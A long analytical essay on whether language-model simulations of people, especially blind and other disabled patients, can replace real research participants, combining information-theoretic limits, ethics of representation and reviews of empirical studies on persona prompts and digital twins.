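The sighted scholar has no first-hand experience of blindness, but she can report that many authors say they would give up no years of life for sight, name those authors, and say whether they were born blind. Her report summarizes testimony, so calling it outside imagination would be misleading. If she then put the books aside, closed her eyes and tried to feel what blindness would be like, her next answer could be outside imagination. The same person can make both kinds of judgment, depending on what she bases them on. Her reading would still leave gaps, because many blind people have never published anything.

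A model trained only on text by blind authors would avoid the mixed flyer's problem. Wang and colleagues' argument would not cover it, because they explicitly make no claim about models trained on text linked to its authors' identities. The model would also learn from what blind people write about cooking and politics, where blindness may never come up. But it could still merge its authors' conflicting views into an answer none of them gave, and it would reproduce any view blind authors had absorbed from sighted people. Unlike the scholar, it might be unable to identify whose testimony its answer came from.

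The perfect predictor would know no more than Mary about what the experience is like. If lack of acquaintance were enough to make a judgment outside imagination, then outside imagination could be flawless, and calling a judgment by that name would no longer be a reason to distrust it. The reason must come from the other three marks. Researchers could establish that a predictor was perfect only by comparing its predictions with blind people's answers, and the result might not hold for other people or after circumstances changed. Any further objection to using its answers in place of blind people's would have to be about something other than accuracy.

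In practice, a simulated respondent whose persona is only a label falls between these cases. It has no first-hand knowledge of the condition and usually receives no correction, its sources mix testimony with outsiders' beliefs, and its errors only sometimes match those of outsiders. "Untested hearsay" describes its answers better than "outside imagination". Both descriptions justify caution, but they suggest different remedies. An outsider who imagines badly might learn to consider how people adapt or what their ordinary days are like, while the remedy for hearsay is to find the original speakers.

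### The limit on what simulated answers can add

Eyal and colleagues concluded that understanding other people better seems to require new information about them. The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, formalizes a related point about simulated respondents.

Let V be what patients value, M everything a model has learned, and A a simulated answer. The mutual information I(V; A) is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about V. Suppose that the answer depends on patients' values only through what the model has already learned. Then someone who knew M would learn nothing more about V from A, so I(V; A | M) = 0. The information that M and A carry together can be split in two ways:

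I(V; M) + I(V; A | M) = I(V; A) + I(V; M | A).

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore

I(V; A) ≤ I(V; M).

Even ten thousand simulated answers together cannot contain more information about patients' values than the model already does. Randomness in the model's choice of words makes the answers differ but adds no information about patients. A model that learns about patients only from text also cannot contain more information about them than that text does.

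Suppose that patients' average value for some health state is either 0.5 or 0.7, and that an economist considers both equally likely. A model's training leads it to the right figure in 70 percent of such cases, and all its simulated patients give the same figure, whether right or wrong. Asking one simulated patient provides 0.12 bits of the 1 bit needed to settle the question, and asking ten thousand provides no more.

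Now suppose that a real patient's answer points to the right figure only 60 percent of the time, and that patients' errors are independent. One real patient is then a worse guide than the model, but the majority of seven patients is right 71 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98 percent. A model can therefore beat a single insider, as in Amin and colleagues' study of toxic comments, and still be a poor replacement for a sample of insiders.

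The inequality has a practical consequence for an AI system that is supposed to learn people's values by asking them. If it asks simulated people who run on its own model, their answers give it no new evidence, and it should not change its beliefs about what real people value:

P(V | M, A) = P(V | M).

A system that wrongly treated the answers as independent evidence would become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the example, ten matching answers, each apparently 70 percent reliable, would seem to justify odds of nearly 4,800 to 1, although the model would still be wrong 30 percent of the time. A system designed to consult real people only when its confidence was low would then stop consulting them. Training a new model on the answers would not help either, because a model that learned about patients only from those answers could hold no more information about them than the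 old one did.

The inequality compares an answer with the information in the model, so a researcher may still learn something from the answer. An economist who has never read anything by a blind author might learn a lot from a model trained on blind authors' writing, just as she might from the sighted scholar. How much she can learn depends on how much information about patients the model contains, which cannot be determined from the inequality.

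It also doesn't account for the effort of using information. Multiplying two large numbers adds no new information, but most people still need to work out the answer. In the same way, simulating a conversation or reasoning through a case could help a system reach a conclusion that its training already supports. GPT-5.4 seemed to identify Americans' preferences between life stories somewhat more often when it reasoned first, although the researchers gave it no new information about them. Eyal and colleagues also allow that taking another's perspective might remind people of things they already know.

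New information about patients raises the limit. If a researcher gives the model data D from real patients, such as interviews or earlier choices, the bound becomes I(V; A) ≤ I(V; M, D). For example, GPT-4 predicted synthetic cancer patients' treatment choices better when it saw ten of a patient's choices instead of five, because the extra choices held information about the individual that the model lacked. Corrections from real patients who read the simulated answers would also add information.

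## Whether a simulation may speak for people, even when it is accurate

Suppose researchers had a model that perfectly predicted blind people's answers. A city planning a new railway station could use it to find out where its blind residents would say to put the tactile paving. Some of those residents might still complain that nobody had asked them.

The objection that a simulation takes people's place is separate from the objection that it misrepresents them. A more accurate model misrepresents fewer people, but it replaces them just as completely, and perhaps more often, because researchers have more reason to trust it.

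Standing is a person's claim to be asked about, and to speak on, matters that concern their own life. People keep that claim even when their answers can be predicted. If a pollster could forecast every vote, citizens would still be entitled to vote. The claim is weaker for surveys, because they decide nothing by themselves and nobody has a right to be in the sample. The British interviews about EQ-5D-5L health states included 1,200 adults, and the millions who weren't interviewed had no grounds for complaint. In surveys, standing belongs mostly to groups. A blind person can't insist on being asked, but can reasonably expect researchers who study blindness to ask some blind people.

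### Who may speak for someone else

Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for other people, especially less privileged ones. Her case for caution runs roughly as follows:

1. What a statement means to its audience, and what effects it has, depend partly on the speaker's social position.
2. When privileged people have spoken for less privileged people, they have often reinforced the oppression of those they spoke for.
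3. Anyone who speaks for others therefore needs more than a correct account of their views.

A language model has no social position, but the people who write persona prompts and publish the answers do. A sighted economist who publishes a simulated blind woman's answer is speaking for blind women, though less visibly than if he had written the answer himself. According to *The Problem of Speaking for Others Redux*, almost every academic text about disability includes a statement of the author's own relationship to it. These statements help readers judge the author's position. A simulated answer that begins "As a blind woman" looks like such a statement, but it is false.

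Under this argument, people may speak for others, but they need a justification. Alcoff recognizes that people who spoke only for themselves might neglect a duty to speak out against oppression. One possible justification is that the group has accepted the speaker. Townsend and Lupin say this can happen through elections and appointments, or informally, when someone takes on the role and nobody objects. A simulated respondent can hardly gain acceptance informally, because people can't object to a spokesperson they have never heard of.

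An audience may treat a simulation as a spokesperson whether or not it should be one. The philosopher Wendy Salkin's *Writers Are Not Congressmen* (2025) calls this audience conferral. Someone becomes an informal political representative when an audience treats them as speaking or acting for others. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that simulations invite this treatment. In 45 written reflections, 24 participants interpreted simulated people's choices as revealing traits of the real groups. Even a choice about where to go first at a fishing tournament could seem to imply that Native Americans avoid social activities. Some participants endorsed these portrayals and others condemned them. Taking a simulation as evidence about a group differs from accepting it as the group's representative, but an official who reads a simulated panel's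 recommendations could easily do both.

### Wrongs done to people as knowers

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice". *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) quotes her definition, a wrong done to someone "specifically in their capacity as a knower" because of prejudicial stereotypes about their identity. One form is testimonial injustice, in which a listener believes someone less because of prejudice. A doctor might discount a patient's account of pain, for example, because she has a psychiatric diagnosis. Applied to simulation, the argument is:

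1. Blind people know things about blindness that others have to learn from them.
2. Leaving them out because of a prejudice about what they could contribute wrongs them as knowers.
3. Some researchers who simulate blind people leave them out for this reason.
4. Those researchers wrong blind people, even if the simulated answers are correct.

The third premise is the doubtful one. A company that simulates all its customers to save money shows no prejudice against any of them. The argument is stronger against a company that interviews its sighted customers and simulates the blind ones. Such selective replacement is plausible. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reports several proposals to make data more diverse by simulating women, racial minorities and other marginalized communities.

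Fricker also describes an injustice that arises when people lack shared concepts for an experience. *On Epistemic Appropriation* (Davis, 2018) clarifies that one group may already have a concept for the experience that other groups lack. For example, many people with chronic illnesses describe their limited daily energy as a number of "spoons". An interviewee can explain this to a researcher who asks about tiredness, and the researcher may then change the question. A model may produce the same word, but nobody with the illness has had a chance to say that the question was wrong.

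Inaccurate simulations can add to the injustice. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) describes a feedback loop in which biased output reduces users' trust in marginalized groups, and fewer people then listen to those groups' own accounts.

*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups, each defined by a combination of identities. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and historically privileged groups more positively. The gap between the models' and people's ratings, measured as average Wasserstein distance, was 1.5 to 2 times the baseline of about 0.32, which reflects how much people's own ratings differed from one trait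 to another.

Khan and colleagues also calculated a Fidelity Parity Ratio, which shows whether a model matches people equally well across groups. They used the four-fifths threshold from American employment law. If an employer hires 50 percent of White applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold and suggests possible discrimination. All five models fell below the threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

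These measures capture only the harm of representing people inaccurately. A model that matched the ratings exactly would have a distance of zero and pass the parity test, but it could still replace all 193 people. A model that was equally inaccurate for every group could also pass the parity test, so the distance matters too. The participants also rated groups rather than answering as members of them, so a perfect match would reproduce popular stereotypes, including any that the groups reject.

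### Taking part in decisions

The disability movement's slogan "nothing about us without us" is a demand for a part in decisions. The argument behind it applies to simulation as follows:

1. People are entitled to take part in decisions that affect them.
2. Taking part means having some influence over the decision, not just supplying information for it.
3. A simulation supplies information but gives the people it simulates no influence.
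4. Simulating disabled people therefore doesn't satisfy their demand to take part.

Agnew and colleagues make a similar argument about technology. They draw on Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that genuine participation redistributes power to people who lack it.

The same objection applies to most surveys. A blind person who answers one has no say in what happens next, and official health-state values come mostly from people without the condition. Replacing these respondents takes little influence away from anyone, but replacing a patient panel takes away much more, because its members can persuade researchers to study something else. The objection is therefore stronger when the people being replaced had more influence.

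But even survey respondents have some power, because they can refuse to answer, reject a question, withdraw or complain. These actions expose mistakes that researchers would otherwise miss and misconduct that they might hide. If so, replacing participants removes a safeguard even when every simulated answer is right. A perfect simulation would refuse and object whenever the real person would, but a researcher could delete the objection and run the model again without anyone else finding out. Agnew and colleagues add that a model will not report an unethical study to a regulator or a journalist. This is the most persuasive of the four arguments, because it assumes no theory of knowledge or representation, only that researchers sometimes need correcting.

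Replacing a person with a simulation removes the choice that person would have had about whether to take part. *StereoTales* (2026) summarizes a related objection, that models cannot replace participants because they lack consent and autonomy, among other things. But the model's lack of consent is not the problem, since nobody needs a model's consent to ask it a question.

### Interviewers try a simulated participant

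In *Simulacrum of Stories*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) studied how experienced interviewers react to simulated participants. They recruited 19 qualitative researchers in the United States, 16 of them academics, and asked each to bring an anonymized transcript from a recent project. Between March and June 2024, the interviewers wrote persona prompts for GPT-4-turbo, interviewed it for 30 to 45 minutes and compared its answers with those of their human participants. They used 44 prompts and received 179 answers, averaging 356 words.

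Many researchers were surprised at first by how closely the model's answers resembled those of real participants. One, whom Kapania and colleagues call Henri, had studied older adults, and the model's comments about care home residents' lack of control over their routines closely matched what his participants had told him. Over several questions, however, differences emerged. The answers were long but abstract, and often combined several people's views into one. Elliot, who studied workers managed by algorithms, found that a simulated worker listed benefits that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience. Cameron simulated a low-income Latina student and a student whose background she left out. The model defined the first by what her community lacked, but gave the second resources and a supportive family.

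Better models might correct these faults, but simulation also lost things that participants do besides answer questions. Daria had assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers too little information about their work, until some drivers told her they had all they needed. The model rarely challenged a question in this way. One of Sophia's participants clearly knew more about a sensitive topic than he was willing to say, and she respected that, but a model may readily supply what such a person would keep private. Other participants wanted to be heard, or introduced words that the researcher then adopted.

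Kapania and colleagues also object that models may use stories people posted online without agreeing to take part in research. For example, a simulated gig worker could reveal methods of resisting an employer that workers had discussed only among themselves. A more accurate simulation would make this problem worse by revealing more.

The study has limitations. The researchers knew which answers came from the model, and several feared that simulation would devalue their profession. They tried only one model, which is now old, and wrote the prompts with little training.

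Most advised against using simulated participants as a main source of data. Some accepted other uses, such as trying out interview questions, teaching students to ask follow-up questions, and studying groups that are unsafe to approach, such as hate groups, or topics that might distress participants. They disagreed about each of these uses. Mario warned that a pilot interview with a model could steer a project towards issues real participants would not have raised, and Jasmine worried that students would learn not to bother building rapport.

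### The reasons for replacing participants

Agnew and colleagues examined 16 proposals to replace human participants, 13 from papers and technical reports and three from companies. The common motives were speed or scale (14 proposals), cost (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protecting people from harm (six). By one proposal's estimate, a model costs about a thirtieth as much as workers on a popular online platform. None of the four common motives was that participants had asked to be replaced. Ten proposals favored substitution, five were mixed and one was critical. The researchers started with prominent proposals, followed their citations and excluded purely conceptual discussions, so these counts do not represent the whole debate.

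Agnew and colleagues separate practical obstacles from conflicts with values. The obstacles include invented facts, opinions that stay fixed after training, poor coverage of minority views, and the lack of measures such as reaction times and facial expressions. Better technology might overcome all of these, but they argue that it would not resolve the conflict with three values: representation, which requires responding to people's interests as they change; inclusion, which requires sharing power with people; and understanding.

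Agnew and colleagues illustrate how researchers understand participants by imagining an alien who wanders into a laboratory and presses buttons that register a preference for one website over another. A researcher can imagine being in a human participant's position and infer what that person's choice meant, but cannot tell whether the alien's choice expressed a preference at all. A language model is less foreign than the alien because it learned from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues think that researchers can trade places with it only to a very limited extent.

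Understanding seems to depend more on accuracy than the other two values do. A researcher could rely on a model whose answers had repeatedly matched blind people's, much as people rely on weather forecasts. She would still miss what a conversation might have taught her, but she would not be like someone guessing at an alien's motives. Inclusion is different because checking the model's answers gives blind people power only if they do the checking and can act on what they find.

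### People who are hard to ask

The best replies to these arguments concern people whom researchers can't easily ask, or whom others already speak for. In each case, it matters whether a simulation adds a perspective that would otherwise be missing or removes the pressure to consult the people themselves.

Some people, such as patients in a coma, cannot answer at all, so others already have to judge what they would want. A simulation based on a patient's earlier choices could give relatives and doctors more evidence to weigh. But people described as unable to take part often could if the researcher adapted the method. Someone who speaks through a communication device may only need a longer interview, and a researcher with a convenient simulation would have less reason to offer one.

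Other people could answer, but doing so might harm them. One proposal in the review by Agnew and colleagues is to use models to test what to say to a suicidal person. No responsible researcher would try untested messages on people in that state, so trying them on a model first silences nobody. The pain of discussing discrimination is a weaker reason to simulate the people who have experienced it. Nikita, an interviewer in the study by Kapania and colleagues, said that transgender participants want people to listen to them, and that researchers should work with community members to learn how to hold difficult conversations. People can often decide for themselves whether an interview would be too distressing.

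A third reply is that simulation could provide data on small minorities and other groups that surveys struggle to reach. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports this argument, along with the argument that simulation allows longer questionnaires because models don't tire. Amin and colleagues note that the pool of available participants shrinks sharply when researchers look for, say, non-binary people in a particular place. But according to *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), the groups that are most expensive to reach are probably also the ones that models simulate worst. If so, simulation saves the most money where it is least accurate and where there are the fewest human answers to reveal the errors.

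Steele and colleagues apply this reply to health research with Panelyze, a system built on Anthropic's Claude. British researchers often consult panels of patients and members of the public about a study's design, but these panels tend to overrepresent majority groups. Panelyze generates personas from underrepresented groups and has them debate, with another persona as chair. Steele and colleagues present it as a first step that improves later discussions with people.

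*Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* (Lammons, Wallis and colleagues, 2026) replies that the missing groups are communities whose involvement requires consent, trust, payment and influence, not just gaps in the data. It argues that even an accurate and inclusive system would displace these people, and that researchers would learn less without talking to them directly. Three of the paper's four authors work in public involvement, so they have a professional interest in the outcome, but the objection identifies a real risk. A team could use Panelyze to prepare better questions and then recruit the people it had simulated, or it could decide that simulating them was enough. Rothschild and colleagues suggest using simulated responses to help identify groups that the human sample should include in larger numbers, which makes recruitment more likely.

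Small communities may also have the opposite problem of too many researchers. If a rare disease affects 200 people in a country and 40 teams each want to interview 20 of them, the average patient will face four interviews. Testing draft questions on a model first could spare patients the worst ones. The community should help decide this, because some members may prefer four interviews to none. Asking members to check simulated answers also gives them work, and Kapania and colleagues warn that reading a false or trivial version of one's own life can be distressing.

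Doctors, relatives and charities already routinely speak for patients, and they may be wrong or out of touch. Sharing an identity with a group does not settle whether someone may speak for it. The Clayman Institute's *Philosophy professor critically reflects on (non)descriptive representation* reports Salkin's definition of a descriptive representative as someone similarly situated to those they speak for in at least one respect, which leaves room for many differences. Berkowitz (2020), in *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap*, describes the philosopher Olúfémi Táiwò's unease at being asked to speak for poor Black people when he himself belongs to an elite.

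This reply shows that human representation is often poor, but not that simulation is better. Patients can argue with a charity's director, resign their membership or start a rival organization. If they can't hold a representative to account in ways like these, the objection to simulation applies to that representative too. A committee without patients might still learn something by asking a model what patients could object to, but patients have a say only if the committee then asks some of them.

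### Positions of professional bodies

The fullest statement from a survey organization is a task force report by Rothschild and colleagues, which the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) released on May 8. AAPOR's executive council commissioned, reviewed and accepted the report, but the opinions are the task force's own. Before discussing accuracy, the task force asks whether a model's answers count as public opinion at all. It says the profession has not agreed on when, if ever, they can replace people's answers. It prefers the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples" because generating answers does not involve sampling anyone.

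The task force accepts using simulated respondents to test a questionnaire before people receive it, for example to find ambiguous questions or broken links between questions, as long as the tests are clearly labelled. It considers filling in missing answers riskier, especially for groups with few or no human respondents, and replacing human respondents entirely the riskiest. Researchers who use AI should disclose what they used it for, how they validated and supervised it, and how many human respondents they had. For a fully simulated poll, they would have to report that they had none. Disclosure lets readers discount the poll, but it doesn't give the people being simulated any power.

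No health regulator appears to have taken a position on simulated patients, though the NHS encourages AI developers to involve patients and the public, arguing that diverse perspectives enrich research. Lammons and colleagues include a checklist for using generative AI in public involvement, but state that their paper is not an official statement of the NHS or of the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds much of the work. They also cite an NHS innovation director's warning that NHS regions have no shared framework for governing AI. In January 2026, the institute ended its national coordinating centre for public involvement, less than a year after opening the contract for it.

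Agnew and colleagues propose conditions beyond disclosure. Participants would help set a project's agenda, monitor whether their simulated substitutes represented their concerns, and have ways to object and seek redress. They could also give up their role, but researchers would have to ask them first.

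## Simulations built on people's own testimony and checked against their answers

Researchers can give a language model one real person's interview or survey answers, rather than just a label describing them, and have it answer further questions as that person. If the person answers the same questions, researchers can count how often the model's answers match.

### From a label to one person's words

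The shortest persona prompts contain only a label, such as "a blind woman". A demographic profile adds facts such as age, education and region, and some prompts add a character sketch. *Persona-L has Entered the Chat* (2024) lists example prompts for simulating Shea, a 33-year-old woman with Down syndrome. One describes Shea as "bursting with enthusiasm and confidence", and another describes her "remarkable courage and determination". Nothing in these prompts comes from a woman with Down syndrome, and their wording idealizes Shea before the model responds.

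A grounded simulation uses one real person's interviews, answers or writing. Long life stories in interview form aren't enough if a model invented them, as it did for those Kang and colleagues used. Companies and many researchers call a grounded simulation a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines the twin's task as answering new questions as the real person would, and calls every twin "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

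### What the 85 percent figure measures

The best-known result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that simulated autistic students). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life story and their views on society. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants also answered a set of questions, and answered them again two weeks later. GPT-4o received the same questions, each with a participant's entire transcript and an instruction to imitate that person.

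On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the simulations picked the participant's answer 68.85 percent of the time. When asked again, participants repeated their own answer 81.25 percent of the time. The simulations therefore matched people 85 percent as often as people matched themselves, a score of 0.85. On this scale, random guessing scores 0.33, and simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, which is 0.14 lower than those given the interview.

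Part of that gain came from questions the interview had already asked in nearly the same words, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues removed 27 such questions and used Claude Opus 5.5 for the remaining 150:

| Information about the person | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
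| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | About 80% |

Adding both interviews and survey answers closed almost two thirds of the gap between how well a demographic persona matched a person's answers and how consistently the person answered. It also made the simulated people less alike, raising the spread of their answers from 70 to 87 percent of the real spread. Demographic personas agreed with the person 61 percent of the time, less often than they agreed with a simulation given no information about the person (75 percent). With the interviews and survey answers added, agreement with the person rose to 73 percent and agreement with the no-information simulation fell to 64 percent.

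Grounding did not improve predictions in games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. Every kind of simulation had an average error between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the group's average for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves but not how they act when something is at stake. Valuing a health state falls somewhere between playing these games and answering a survey, because people say what they would give up but don't have to give it up.

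The 2024 version reported that interviews made accuracy more equal across racial groups. In the revision, interviews alone widened the racial gap in accuracy by 1.8 percentage points compared with demographic personas, although combining interviews with survey answers narrowed the gaps between education groups and between income groups. The researchers did not compare disabled with nondisabled participants. After the team collected the data, three of its members co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds a stake in the company.

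### Twins in new studies

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other subjects. In an earlier study, these twins had scored 88 percent on a ratio like the one Park and colleagues used. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular news article. Most of the material was unlike anything used to build the twins.

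Their measure of accuracy gives credit for near misses. It is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the length of the scale, so answering 6 for someone who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between twins' and people's answers across participants:

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation |
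|---|---|---|
| None (random numbers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Suppose one person rates their lack of control over life at 2 and another at 4. Demographic personas might both answer 3, while twins answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

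Even the twins' averages were poor, missing the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly as accurate as asking ten real people. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also correctly answered factual questions that people got wrong, and they were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. Pew's twins also had trouble with differences between groups.

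These results look much worse than those from the interviews, but the two teams asked about different things. Many of the survey questions in the interview study covered subjects people had discussed in their two-hour interviews, such as work, family and religion. Few people have ever said anything relevant to whether they would share a particular article. The model may also explain part of the difference, since Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any that Peng and colleagues tried.

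### Questions the person never addressed

Park and colleagues' revision contains the most direct evidence of how often the transcripts already reveal people's survey answers. Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and labelled, for each survey question, whether the person had stated the answer, implied it or done neither. On average, a transcript stated the answer to 10.5 percent of the questions and implied it for another 31 percent. For questions about political, social and moral attitudes, it stated the answer to only 1 or 2 percent and either stated or implied it for about a quarter.

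Some implications are nearly certain. A participant who said "I've been on disability for about 17 years" presumably has no supervisor at work. Others are guesses based on a type of person, as when the model inferred a view on the death penalty because someone described themselves as very liberal. When the transcript neither stated nor implied the answer, the interview simulation was still 5 percentage points more accurate than a demographic persona, so people's stories carry some information that the labels "stated" and "implied" don't capture.

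Grounding a simulation in an interview therefore turns only some of its answers into reported testimony. If a blind woman told the interviewer that she would give up no years of life to see, the simulated answer "none" reports what she said, and anyone can find the passage. This fixes the main problem with hearsay, which is that nobody can identify the speaker. If she said only that she enjoys her job and is tired of inaccessible websites, "none" is the model's inference. If she never discussed her blindness, the answer comes mostly from the model's general beliefs but is now attributed to her. By the information argument, the interview raises the limit on what a simulated answer can contain only for subjects the interview bears on.

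All three answers would look the same in a spreadsheet. Researchers could tell them apart by requiring the model to cite a supporting passage for every answer, as Claude did when it labelled the transcripts, and treating any uncited answer as a guess. For many questions they could also contact the woman again, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

### Patients who can no longer answer

Most of the discussion of grounded simulation in medicine concerns patients who can't be asked again. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a statistical model could use characteristics such as age, occupation and religion to predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out a central objection, that treatment should follow the patient's own values rather than the choices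 of other people of the same age or race.

The proposed answer is a "personalised patient preference predictor", a language model that developers would tune on the patient's own messages and other records. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* set out the idea in 2024 and reported no known system of this kind that had been built or tested. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a later reply to critics, still describes the benefits as conditional ("if realized"). The closest tests, Cheng and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4, used synthetic patients.

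Even a perfect predictor of this kind could reproduce what people imagine about a condition they have never had. It aims at the values patients held when they could last decide for themselves, and many wrote their messages before they fell ill. For example, a woman might have written at 40 that she could never bear dialysis, without having experienced it. Perfect twins of the healthy people in the dialysis study would have repeated their overly gloomy estimates. There may be good reasons to respect what someone wanted before an illness, but a twin is evidence about life with a condition only if it draws on testimony from someone who has already lived with it.

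### A simple predictor to beat

A simulation's percentage of correct answers means little by itself, because always giving a group's most common answer to each question can be right most of the time. The simulation should at least be more accurate than that.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) applied this kind of test to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models. They used half of a survey's respondents to make a lookup table of the most common answer for each combination of demographic facts. They then used the table to predict the other half's answers, and gave the models the same people's demographic facts.

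On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9 percent of the time. The best model tied with it, and a standard regression reached 62.2 percent. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8 percent of the time, while the models scored between 17.0 and 24.9 percent when they had to give a single answer. They did better when asked for probabilities instead, but none reached 28 percent. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the conclusion.

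The models also gave too much weight to identity. Among real Americans, political views account for about 1.5 percent of the variance in confidence in banks, but in one simulation they accounted for 67 percent. Such errors could mislead a charity that wants to know which group most needs its help. When Chen and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 to find the group with the most extreme view on a question, it picked the wrong one in half of the American cases and 72 percent of the international ones.

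This test is somewhat unfair to simulation because the lookup table requires human answers to the same question, and researchers often use simulated respondents because they have no such answers. The models predicted individuals' answers less accurately than a crude summary of real answers did, but the table can't make predictions for a new question. The result also provides little evidence about grounded simulations, since Chen and colleagues gave the models only demographic facts.

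A fairer test withholds some questions from both the simulation and the methods it is compared with. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports such a test for groups rather than individuals. On withheld questions from surveys the system had seen in training, about 4.5 percent of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1 percent for a statistical model and 5.6 percent for the national figure. The improvement is modest, but it shows that a simulation can do better than both alternatives.

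### Stability and accuracy within the group

A result should also hold under reasonable changes to the method. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways. Each simulated person completed a scale measuring belief that the world is just and another comparing feelings towards Black and White Americans. The two scales correlated at 0.26 among the real people, while the simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 depending on the method. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, and raising the temperature to 1.5 changed it to −0.18.

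The human figure was uncertain too, because 85 people is a small sample. The correlations in two random halves of the sample typically differed by 0.24, and a typical simulation missed the human figure by 0.26. A single simulation was therefore about as reliable as a few dozen people. But a researcher who tries many methods can keep whichever one gives the expected result.

One safeguard is to choose the method using half of the human data and test it on the other half. In this experiment, the best method matched the first half almost exactly (0.169 against 0.165), but gave −0.02 for the second half, where the true figure was 0.36. The procedure worked better with 500 people in a repeat of Argyle and colleagues' third study, where the chosen method's correlation with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The order of the answer options also matters. Reversing it changed about 10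 percent of the Claude models' answers to the American questions in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, while repeating the same prompt changed 1 to 3 percent.

A method that is accurate for the whole population can still be inaccurate for the group of interest. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a study in which a correction designed for the population reduced the error for non-Hispanic White people by 44.7 percent but increased it for women by 58.5 percent. Suppose two groups are the same size, and simulated health-state values are 0.30 too low for people who have been ill for years but correct for the newly ill. Adding the average error of 0.15 to every answer makes the overall average correct, but the long-term patients' values are still 0.15 too low and the newly ill patients' values are now 0.15 too high.

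### Correction with a small human sample

If a simulation fails some of these checks, researchers can still use real patients' answers to correct its average. Suppose a large sample of simulated patients values a health state at 0.45 on average. A researcher asks 50 real patients, simulates each of them, and finds that the real patients' answers are on average 0.15 higher than the simulated ones. The corrected estimate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60.

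The 50 patients might have averaged 0.62 and their simulated counterparts 0.47. Without the simulation, the researcher would have reported 0.62. Simulated patients in general averaged 0.45, slightly less than the counterparts, which suggests that these 50 patients happen to be slightly better off than most. The simulation's only contribution is to correct for this by lowering the patients' average by 0.02, to 0.60.

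The adjustment helps only if the simulation can tell patients apart. Let Ȳ be the real patients' average, F̄₅₀ their counterparts' average and F̄ the average of the large simulated sample. With a weight w on the adjustment, the estimate is

Ȳ − w(F̄₅₀ − F̄).

A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives 0.60. If the simulated sample is large enough for F̄ to have almost no error, the variance of the estimate with n real patients is

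(σ_Y² − 2wρσ_Yσ_F + w²σ_F²) / n,

where σ_Y and σ_F are the standard deviations of real and simulated answers, and ρ is the correlation between patients and their counterparts. The variance is smallest when w = ρσ_Y/σ_F, which leaves

(1 − ρ²)σ_Y² / n.

Without the simulation it would be σ_Y²/n, so the best possible use of unlimited simulated answers multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ²:

| Correlation | Reduction in variance | Real patients that 50 are worth |
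|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 52 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 139 |

Peng and colleagues' twins had an average correlation of 0.20. At that level, simulation adds as much precision as two extra patients, and estimating the weight from only 50 people would cancel about half of that gain. Each person spent almost two and a half hours giving the 500 answers behind their twin, so interviewing two more patients would be far easier. The twins did better on some outcomes, such as feelings of lacking control, where the correlation of 0.56 would reduce the variance by 31 percent.

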